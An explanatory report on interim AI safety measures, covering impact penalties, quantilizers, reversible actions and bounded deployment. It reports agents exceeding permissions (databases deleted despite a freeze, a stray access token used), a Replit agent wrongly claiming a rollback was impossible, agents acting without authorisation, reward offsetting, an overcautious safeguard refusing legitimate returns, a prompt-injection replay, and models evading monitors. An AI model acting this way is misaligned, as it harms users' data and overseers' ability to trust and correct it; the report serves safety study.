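Nobody knows what range of penalties would make the system useful but still safe. One could start with a penalty so heavy that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might produce no action and the next might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There may even be no safe setting, since the mere news that an advanced AI had done something could affect the economy and the future of AI.

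### What should the agent compare its actions with?

Both measures need a baseline, and the obvious choices produce strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested three of these baselines in grid-worlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. For each penalty, they trained an agent over 10,000 attempts, repeated this with 20 random seeds, and scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (desired).

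The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. In one test, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal elsewhere. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. Agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent this, and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty made things worse. Outside the test, an agent like this would have a reason to interfere with anyone doing something irreversible.

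The agent can instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But this baseline causes problems when the task is to rescue something. In another test, the agent earned reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as impact for as long as it stayed intact. With the discounted relative reachability penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting. An AI doctor with such an objective might have a reason to undo a cure after being rewarded for it.

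Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized only once for moving the vase, when it moves it, and afterwards the rescued vase is part of the baseline. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi and the vase problems. However, an agent that puts a vase on a moving belt has not broken anything yet, so it must also predict what would happen over the following steps if it did nothing more.

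Doing nothing can also cause harm, however. If an agent driving along a winding road stops acting at any moment, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent might take its hands off the wheel because that counts as the least disruptive action. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but someone would have to define safe inaction for each task. This works when the task is narrow, but it gives up some of the generality that made the approach attractive.

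Armstrong and Levinstein note that many AI systems that each have a small impact could together have a large one. They suggest making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, but say this only patches one problem and doesn't prove there are no others. They also use this indifference to let low-impact systems produce a large benefit together. Suppose a laser must deflect an asteroid, and one system calculates the horizontal aim while another calculates the vertical. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own answer to change nothing. Their combined answers aim the laser correctly and deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if either system can observe that the other is running.

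### From grid-worlds to office software

Krakovna and colleagues also tested a box that the agent has to push out of its way. Pushing it down is quicker but leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. Pushing it sideways leaves it movable, although the agent ends up on the far side and can't restore the exact starting position. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, treats both moves as equally bad. Agents using it scored 0, while those using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. These results somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers chose *β* for each test using the hidden safety score, which a real-world developer would not have.

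Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five grid-worlds, which involved a wedged box, a person in the way, an off-switch, a rescued vase and a moving pallet. The method passed all five tests when it used the stepwise baseline and a nine-step forecast, but each of four altered versions failed at least one. An earlier form of relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass as well with the same design choices.

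Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. The agents normally had 30 of them, but five were enough in the box test. Damage that can't be undone seems to interfere with most goals, so protecting a few arbitrary goals also protects many that nobody thought to list. This is the best evidence that a developer can limit side effects without first describing what people value.

Those worlds had only dozens of possible states, but SafeLife, a game built by Wainwright and Eckersley, has billions. Coloured cells grow and die by simple rules, and the agent earns reward for building some patterns or removing others. It earns nothing for the fragile green cells. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Ordinary agents learned the game well but did a lot of damage.

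Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents on four SafeLife tasks for about five million steps each, or six million in one case. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from random exploration. Compared with an agent trained without a penalty, the results were:

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
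| Build patterns (easy) | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns (easy) | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% |

The penalty cut damage in every task, by between a quarter and almost three-quarters, and usually reduced task performance only slightly. But considerable damage remained. The agents were also playing levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to rise as the number of different levels grew. The agents stopped moving altogether when the penalty was heavier. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which the researchers couldn't explain. They advise developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

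Agents built on language models now work with email, calendars and company records, where they can easily cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 such models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked every change the agent made against the list. In a typical failure, the agent answered a customer's email as requested but also added an unrequested comment to a linked internal ticket.

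The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and about half of those runs affected someone outside the organisation. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The agents did worst on ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward "Alice's email" when there were two candidates. The models were instructed to ask which one the user meant, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of such cases. Even among runs that completed an unambiguous task, 4.1% included an unauthorised change.

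None of the models in this test had a low-impact penalty, so it measures the problem but not whether such a penalty would reduce it. The test also counts every action a model took without permission, whether or not it did harm. In a smaller trial with three models, requiring confirmation cut violations by 52–71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13–17 percentage points.

### Quantilizers

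Another approach limits how hard an AI system searches for the best strategy, instead of measuring the system's impact. A system that searches for the single best way to make money on the stock market might earn a fortune by crashing the market, which a human trader would almost never try. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do in the same position. It ranks them by how well they should achieve the goal and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of what people do.

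This gives a guarantee that holds even if nobody can say what the harms are:

1. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, and let *C*(*a*) be its unknown cost, which is never below zero.
2. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction *q* and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so its new probability *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*.
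3. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of *Q*(*a*)*C*(*a*) over all actions. This is at most the sum of *D*(*a*)*C*(*a*)/*q*, which is 1/*q* times the expected cost of the trusted distribution.

If an action drawn from the trusted distribution causes a disaster one time in a million, and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most one time in 10,000. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action ranks in the top hundredth, in which case a system that always chose the highest-ranked action could cause a disaster every time. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves more of the stated goal.

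A developer can easily build something close to a quantilizer by drawing 100 answers from a trusted language model and using the best one. The chance that any of the 100 is disastrous is at most 100 times the chance for a single draw, which gives the same limit of one in 10,000. Training a system to behave this way on its own is harder, and a contributor to the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls it an open problem.

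The guarantee depends on how rarely the trusted distribution leads to disaster. If actions drawn from that distribution cause a disaster once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could cause one once in ten times. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out by testing. A developer would need about three million trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

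The risk also builds up over repeated choices, as in Turchin's example of repeated questions. Over 10,000 independent choices, the quantilizer's chance of causing at least one disaster could reach about 63%, compared with 1% for the trusted distribution. Plans that take several steps can increase the risk even more. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each of which a person would take one time in 1,000. A person would take all three one time in a billion. A quantilizer could be 100 times as likely to take each action, or one time in ten, so it could take all three one time in 1,000, a million times as often as a person.

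One remedy is to rank whole plans and choose among them, so that the factor applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for agents that act over many steps. But people have far less experience with complete long-term plans than with single actions, so a trustworthy distribution over plans is harder to obtain.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the proof also assumes that the things missing from the stated goal are harms. If they can also be large benefits, human behaviour may look harmless on average because great harms and great benefits cancel out, and a quantilizer could select the harms. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimiser learned to lean until it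 fell over. Quantilizers did better than the optimiser in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human players, they did clearly better in the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two.

That is a modest gain for the risk. A quantilizer is most useful when *q* is small, because it can then do much better than people usually do, but its guarantee is also weakest then.

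### Whether low impact already requires alignment

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes low impact as getting a system to do its task and "do nothing else". The most basic objection is that a system which sincerely tries to do nothing else is already partly aligned. Interim measures are supposed to help when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended, but a low-impact penalty is itself a goal they could fail to give it.

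The strength of the objection depends on the kind of failure. Sometimes the developer specifies the wrong goal and the system pursues it, as with the robot and the vase. A penalty helps here, and the grid-world and SafeLife experiments are evidence of that. In other cases the goal is right, but training produces a system that pursues something else. Such a system may not try to avoid the penalty any more than it tries to do the task. The experiments provide little evidence about these cases because the researchers assumed that the agents were maximising the reward they had been given.

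Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 10% chance of writing a harmful goal, and that training has a separate 5% chance of producing a system that ignores its given goal and does harm. The total risk is 14.5%. A penalty that prevents nine in ten of the harms from badly written goals reduces it to about 6%. Even a perfect penalty could not bring the risk below 5%, because it would not affect a system that ignores its goal, so further work on the penalty soon stops helping, as with barriers that share a weakness.

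Defenders can reply that low impact is easier to teach than human values. Agents given random auxiliary goals avoided damage without any information about what people care about, which supports this. But an AI system can still fail to learn an easier goal. The office agents were plainly instructed to ask before guessing and often ignored the instruction. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers gave the instruction in a prompt and didn't train the models to follow it.

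A better reply is to apply the penalty from outside the system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation in this way for language-model agents. The main agent proposes several actions, and weaker overseers score how far each one departs from a cautious default. A separate rule then weighs the agent's preference against these scores. In a test on software tasks, this restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against its users. The arrangement doesn't need the agent to care about its impact, so the objection largely doesn't apply.

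The method does need overseers who can recognise a harmful action, which gets harder as the agent becomes more capable than they are. Its rule becomes stricter after each harmful outcome and more lenient after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. Because it learns from its mistakes, it suits frequent errors that people can survive but offers little protection against a disaster that happens only once.

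## Reversible action: letting AI agents do only what can be undone

A developer can also check whether someone could undo each action an agent proposes, which is simpler than assessing the agent's overall impact. The agent then takes reversible actions freely and needs a person's approval for the rest.

Restricting agents to reversible actions is attractive because nobody has to judge whether an action is wise or why the agent chose it. If an agent renames 500 files badly, their owner can restore the old names, whether the agent misread the request or was working against the owner. People can save their attention for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a contract or deleting the only copy of a record.

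Reversibility also helps when the agent has done nothing wrong but the user changes their mind. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that an agent's "flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Even a more capable agent can't reverse a payment that has settled. Developers can only reduce the harm from irreversible actions by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a way to cancel an order or leaving the irreversible steps until last.

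### Learning what can be undone

The idea is older than language models. Researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if further actions can restore the state that preceded it. Early work on safe exploration was stricter and counted an action as safe only if the agent could still reach every other state afterwards. The reachability penalties described earlier are based on a similar idea. Such tests suit small worlds in which a program can work out every consequence.

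Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had agents learn the answer instead. A robot that learns by trial and error usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt, and a bad attempt may break the robot or the glasses it is cleaning. The researchers trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One does the task and the other returns everything to the starting state:

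1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. Before the robot carries it out, the reset policy estimates its chances of getting back afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the estimate is simply the probability of success.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the robot doesn't take it, and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy repeatedly fails to get back, a person resets the robot by hand.

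In a small grid-world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing the task down. In a simulation where a robot arm could knock a puck out of its own reach, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In another, where a simulated cheetah could run off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward.

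Each remaining manual reset, however, may mean that the agent got into a state it couldn't leave. The reset policy is least reliable early in training, when it has had little training on which states are traps. Learning about traps by getting caught in them is acceptable when only a puck is at stake, but it is a poor way to find out which actions cause irreversible damage.

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposes learning what is reversible from the order of events. If two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible probably happened between them. In recordings of a kitchen, a glass would always be whole before it was broken, while a door would be open before it was closed about as often as the reverse. The method needs no labelled examples, but it can learn little about a disaster that no recording contains. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging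 reversibility over a fixed period, which misses ways back that take longer, and for applying one threshold to every situation. Its alternative updates an estimate of reversibility as the agent acts and adds an explicit rollback step.

### Rewinding the agent and repairing the world

The internal state of an agent built on a language model is the text of its instructions, reasoning and observations so far. Zhai and colleagues point out that software can always rewind this state by deleting the later part of the text. Actions on the outside world are harder to undo, and Zhai and colleagues sort them into four classes: reversible; compensable, which can only be compensated for, as when a ticket is cancelled for a fee; irreversible; and idempotent, such as reading a file, which changes nothing.

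Rewinding only an agent's internal state can lead it to repeat actions. For example, an agent returned to the moment before a payment has no memory of paying, so it may pay again unless a separate record survives the rewind.

The internal state is also harder to repair when an agent keeps memories between sessions, because a false memory may already have shaped summaries, permissions and the memories of other agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on such systems. They found much more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

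The simplest way to repair the world is to save the earlier state before acting and load it again afterwards. This doesn't work for a task that spans several organisations, since an airline won't restore its database because one customer's trip fell through. The usual answer comes from a 1987 database paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, who proposed what they called sagas. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, and then fails to book a car:

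1. As each booking succeeds, the software records how to compensate for it.
2. When the car booking fails, the software stops making new bookings.
3. It runs the compensating actions in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then the flight.
4. The traveller pays any cancellation fees, which no later step recovers.

The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones, as when a hotel discount requires a valid flight.

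*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent systems that adapt this approach to language models. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions while planning a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud computing systems, divides its work into small transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. Its "Undo Agent" maintains a stack of the actions taken, and the system keeps or reverts each transaction based on a measure of severity.

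Undoing only part of a job can also save work. When a user changes a request, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, keeps everything before it, and undoes or compensates for what came after. In 1,008 test runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting over, and the agents wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

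### Finding the way back before acting

Kang and colleagues object that people can inspect the recovery path in these systems only after the agent has acted. Their own system, POLAR, looks for a way back first:

1. A person lists in advance how each tool's effects could be undone or compensated for, if at all.
2. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR checks the current state of the database, for example whether a booking still meets the conditions for cancellation.
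3. It searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change.
4. It scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse gets a score *w*, the author's confidence in that entry. A compensating step gets *w*(1 − *loss*), where the loss reflects what it leaves behind, such as a fee. An effect on outsiders, or one that uses something up for good, scores 0.
5. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. If the score is below 0.80, or POLAR finds no complete sequence, it refuses the action.

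With a confidence of 0.9, for instance, a loss of 0.1 gives 0.81 and POLAR allows the action, while a loss of 0.2 gives 0.72 and POLAR blocks it.

Rating a sequence of actions by its least reversible step catches a single action that can't be undone, but doesn't account for how small chances of failure add up. If each of 100 undo steps independently worked 99% of the time, all 100 would work only about 37% of the time.

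Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR improved average task scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher at the airline, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most scores at the shop fell, one of them from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often refused to process returns and exchanges there, although customers can reasonably ask for them.

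POLAR's gains on the airline tasks may not come from finding recovery paths. A version that refused nearly every change gained 0.087, about the same as the full system's 0.080. The task scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and the researchers never ran the recovery sequences to see whether they worked.

### Five classes of action

The most detailed attempt to sort real tools is by Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*. They define five classes and suggest a rule for each:

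| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | Saving a new version of code | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Closing a browser tab with unsaved text | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorisation |

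An action counts as R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. The user or agent responsible must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A log that records every deletion may satisfy only the first condition.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. They rated 62.1% as R0, 5.8% as R1, 3.4% as R2, 7.3% as R3 and 21.5% as R4. Among the 203 tools that change something, 57% were R4 and only 15% were R1. An agent restricted to the first two classes could therefore read a great deal but change very little. (These figures count tools, and don't show how often agents use them.)

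The ratings are also uncertain. Sufi, one of the paper's authors, reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and reached a decision on 148. The new rating matched the original in 75 cases, was more cautious in 67 and was less cautious in six. Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 original R1 ratings, where disagreement matters most because R1 covers the changes an agent may make without asking. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Because the reviewer was an author and relied on AI help, the review can't settle which ratings are right.

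Toolmakers' own labels are a poor substitute. The protocol lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no label for an action that people can compensate for. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes, and the results differed from their ratings for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, the labels would have let an agent act without approval where the ratings required it.

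A single edit to a private document shows how the parts fit together:

1. The agent proposes to rewrite a paragraph. The edit would overwrite the only copy, so the classifier treats it as R4.
2. The document's owner has set up an exception. If the software first saves the old version, and the owner can restore it, the edit counts as R1.
3. The software saves the old version and confirms that it has done so. If this fails, the edit goes back to R4 and the agent must wait for approval.
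4. The edit is now R1, so the agent makes it and notifies the owner.
5. The owner dislikes the result. By then a colleague has changed another paragraph, so the recovery software compares the saved, edited and current versions and removes only the agent's change.

The classifier handles only the decision in this process. Whoever deploys the agent has to supply the backup and the recovery software.

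### How many approvals, and what they catch

Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of 2,158 runs by the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see when these rules would interrupt an agent. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent in the data it was reading. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible.

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
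|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, with tracking of what the agent has read | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The 11 extra cases all come from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read some data. This is sensible, since a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. But when Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the reversibility rule caught 18 cases, as many as the simpler rule.

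Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of approvals, although reducing interruptions is much of the reason for doing it. In ordinary runs, the agent would have had to stop for approval on more than one in five of its actions. Only 119 of the 770 successful ordinary runs would have needed no approval. Saving copies of files before the agent added to them removed just one of the 1,904 approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi didn't run the agent again under the new rules, so the replay can't show whether people would have refused the harmful actions or how the agent would have responded.

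### When an undo destroys something else

Waghmare and Sufi also tested in small experiments whether undoing works as the classes assume. Restoring a saved copy of a file worked when nobody else had changed the file. If someone had since edited another paragraph, restoring the copy erased that edit in all four test files. Comparing the three versions, as in the example above, preserved it. If both edits were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

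They found similar problems with Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Undoing an ordinary saved version, or commit, worked. When the agent was merging two lines of work, the same undo command restored the files but lost the markers of the unfinished merge. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's instead of the agent's.

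An agent can usually undo creating a database table by deleting it. But if someone has added a row in the meantime, deleting the table also deletes that row. The database then looks as it did before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would pass even though the row was lost. A safe undo has to remove the mistake and keep whatever other people have done since.

These experiments covered a few deliberately chosen cases in which edits happened one after another. They don't show how often recovery fails in practice or what happens when two people write at the same time.

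### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out deleted a live database despite a freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. It would therefore be unwise to rely on an agent's account of what people can undo. Like restoring a whole-file copy, Replit's rollback also discards every change since the checkpoint, including the user's own, according to documentation quoted by The Stack.

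In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems using a stored record of what exists. As Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the agent loaded an old record and then ran a command to remove everything listed in it. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work from a separate course platform, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. Grigorev was watching and let the command run because the agent's explanation seemed logical.

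Two months later, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a login problem in a test system and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command, which deleted the live data and the backups on the same volume within nine seconds. PocketOS was left with a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. By 27 April the hosting company, Railway, had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

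| Case | What the agent deleted | What came back | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Records of executives and companies | The data | The time spent on recovery |
| Grigorev | Course platform, student work and backups | The data, after 24 hours | A day of service |
| PocketOS | Live data and attached backups | The data, within about three days | A Saturday's normal business and many hours of manual work |

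Whether a customer could undo a deletion like the one at PocketOS depended on how they made it. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but the same request through its programming interface took effect at once, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway recovered the PocketOS data and says it keeps separate backups at another site in case of disaster. But earlier that month, its staff had told another customer that a deletion through the programming interface was permanent, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026).

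Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. This made a dangerous action reversible without changing the agent, which is the kind of remedy Zhai and colleagues recommend. PocketOS had also relied on written rules that told the agent not to run destructive commands, and the agent broke them.

The data was recovered in all three cases, but in two of them only because a provider held a copy that its customer couldn't reach. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, neither of those two deletions was R1, and an agent should have asked before making them.

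### What undoing cannot reach

Deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget a secret, and copied weights can't be taken back either. Waghmare and Sufi rate any intended disclosure to outsiders as R4, but they rate a change that only triggers a notification by whether someone can reverse the change itself. An agent could therefore reveal information through an automatic email about an edit that counts as restorable.

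Restoring a state also doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital might recover them perfectly an hour later, but too late for a patient who needed treatment during that hour. In the physical world, even a brief mistake can cause permanent harm, as when a car crashes. The classes measure how recoverable an action is, not how severe, and Waghmare and Sufi say developers still need separate limits on severity and authority.

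Approval is a weak safeguard if people stop reading the requests. At the rate in the replay, someone overseeing 50 tasks a day would receive about 79 requests daily. If one in 1,000 were harmful, that person would see a harmful one only about every 13 working days. Even an attentive person may approve a disastrous command, as Grigorev in effect did.

Individually reversible steps can also add up to irreversible damage. An agent might shorten the time a company keeps its backups, switch off the alert for missing ones and then corrupt some records. The company could reverse each step on the day it happened, but if nobody notices until the last good backup has expired, the records are gone. Tracking a whole session, as Waghmare and Sufi do for data leaks, catches one such pattern, but a misaligned agent could look for others. It could also look for a route that the rules don't cover, like the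 one the PocketOS agent found without any evident wish to do harm.

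## Bounded deployment: limiting where, for whom and with what authority a system works

The PocketOS agent could get from a test system to live data only because it found a stray access token. Bounded deployment is meant to block such access in advance. The deployer limits which tasks a system does, who may use it, what it can reach and what it may do there, then relaxes these limits as evidence about its behaviour accumulates.

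### Widening use as evidence accumulates

Limiting how much a system is used reduces the number of failures that happen before anyone can respond. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes a damaging mistake in one task out of 10,000, and that people need a day to notice and stop it. An agent that does a million tasks a day makes about 100 such mistakes in that time. One that does 1,000 tasks a day takes ten days on average to make its first, and people will probably stop it before the second, so the developer discovers the same fault with about a hundredth of the damage.

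Small trials miss rare faults, so it makes sense to expand deployment in steps. After 1,000 tasks without a mistake, a developer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about three in 1,000, which would still allow 3,000 mistakes in a million tasks. A clean record at one scale therefore supports expanding the system's use somewhat, but is weak evidence that releasing it to everyone would be safe.

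This reasoning holds only if people notice the early failures and can survive them. It also assumes that the system will behave the same way once it has more power, and a misaligned system might not.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues divide the limits into three parts. The first is the deployment context, which combines a use case with an environment. An army that uses an AI system only to transcribe old documents takes a much smaller risk than one that uses it in a targeting system.

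They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would do severe harm and could spread because the setting is complex or leaves little time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

A cascading failure occurs when a malfunction in one system spreads to others that depend on it. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to look for these dependencies before deployment, among ordinary software as well as AI systems. They can do this by working out how things might go wrong and having people attack the system to find its weaknesses.

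The other two parts are affordances and permissions. An agent that can open a social media site has an affordance, and it may have permission to read posts there but not to publish them. For each affordance, the deployer should ask whether the task needs it, and then what else the agent could do with it. For example, an agent that can create cloud accounts might use them to get more computing power or raise its own privileges.

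For permissions, Stix and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, an established rule in computer security that each user or program should have only the authority its task requires. They also want deployers to consider how much oversight a permission removes. For example, an agent permitted to run any code on a machine can act without its user knowing.

Rules about what an agent may do restrain a misaligned agent only if software enforces them. PocketOS's written rules did not stop its agent. Withholding the means to take an action is usually safer than forbidding it, since an agent can't misuse a login it doesn't have and can't find.

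Stix and colleagues argue for this framework but have not tested it experimentally. They expect it to help now and in the near future, but doubt it will be enough for more capable systems later. They recommend reviewing the limits at set intervals.

### An agent that maintains a hospital's scheduling software

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to maintain the software that books its appointments. It might set these limits:

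| | What the hospital gives the agent | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Repairs to the scheduling software, at the request of two named engineers | Booking patients, ranking them by urgency, work on clinical systems |
| Affordances | The program's code, a test copy with invented patients, error logs without names | Live records, backups, email, the internet, staff logins |
| Permissions | Editing the test copy, running tests, proposing changes | Installing changes on the live system, altering its own permissions, switching off monitoring |

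An engineer reviews each change the AI agent proposes, installs it in one clinic, and keeps the old version ready to restore. The hospital can be fairly sure that the agent can't delete the live database or leak patients' details, even without knowing the agent's goals.

The worst remaining harm would come from a faulty change that the engineer approves. Suppose a repair drops follow-up appointments for patients who have moved house, and testing misses the fault because none of the invented patients ever moves. If the hospital makes 2,000 appointments a day, loses 1% of them and notices after five days, 100 patients will have lost an appointment. If the change ran in only one of ten equal clinics, the number would be ten. The hospital can restore the software in minutes and ring the patients, but it can't undo the harm to someone whose cancer spread during the delay.

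The fault could also spread to other systems. Software that plans staffing might treat the missing appointments as a quiet week and schedule fewer nurses, leaving too few when the patients returned. The hospital should therefore compare the number of appointments with the usual figure before any other system uses it.

A misaligned agent might plant such a fault deliberately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) includes among its examples of risk a model that can insert hidden flaws that survive expert review. Once agents can do that, an engineer's approval offers much less protection, and the hospital would need to add other checks or give the agent a narrower task.

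### Thresholds for release

A hospital can limit only its own agent, while the developer decides whether a model is available at all. The main developers have published rules for this decision. Most follow a pattern that Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes, in which if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer delays its deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree to such a rule.

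The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. For loss of control it sets out three tiers:

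| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completes tasks of many steps, but below the level of human experts. Deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to. |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks. Can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects. Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. |

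OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The decision to deploy depends on whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, which is a matter of judgement as much as measurement. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a single round of testing may not reveal all its capabilities. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

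That happened on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for work involving Astra, began monitoring every use of the model with tools, and temporarily slowed its training of new models.

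*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the 2025 version for not specifying how to respond to Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document by the time Astra came close to that level. The threshold did prompt action, but it provided less of a plan than the name "Preparedness Framework" implies.

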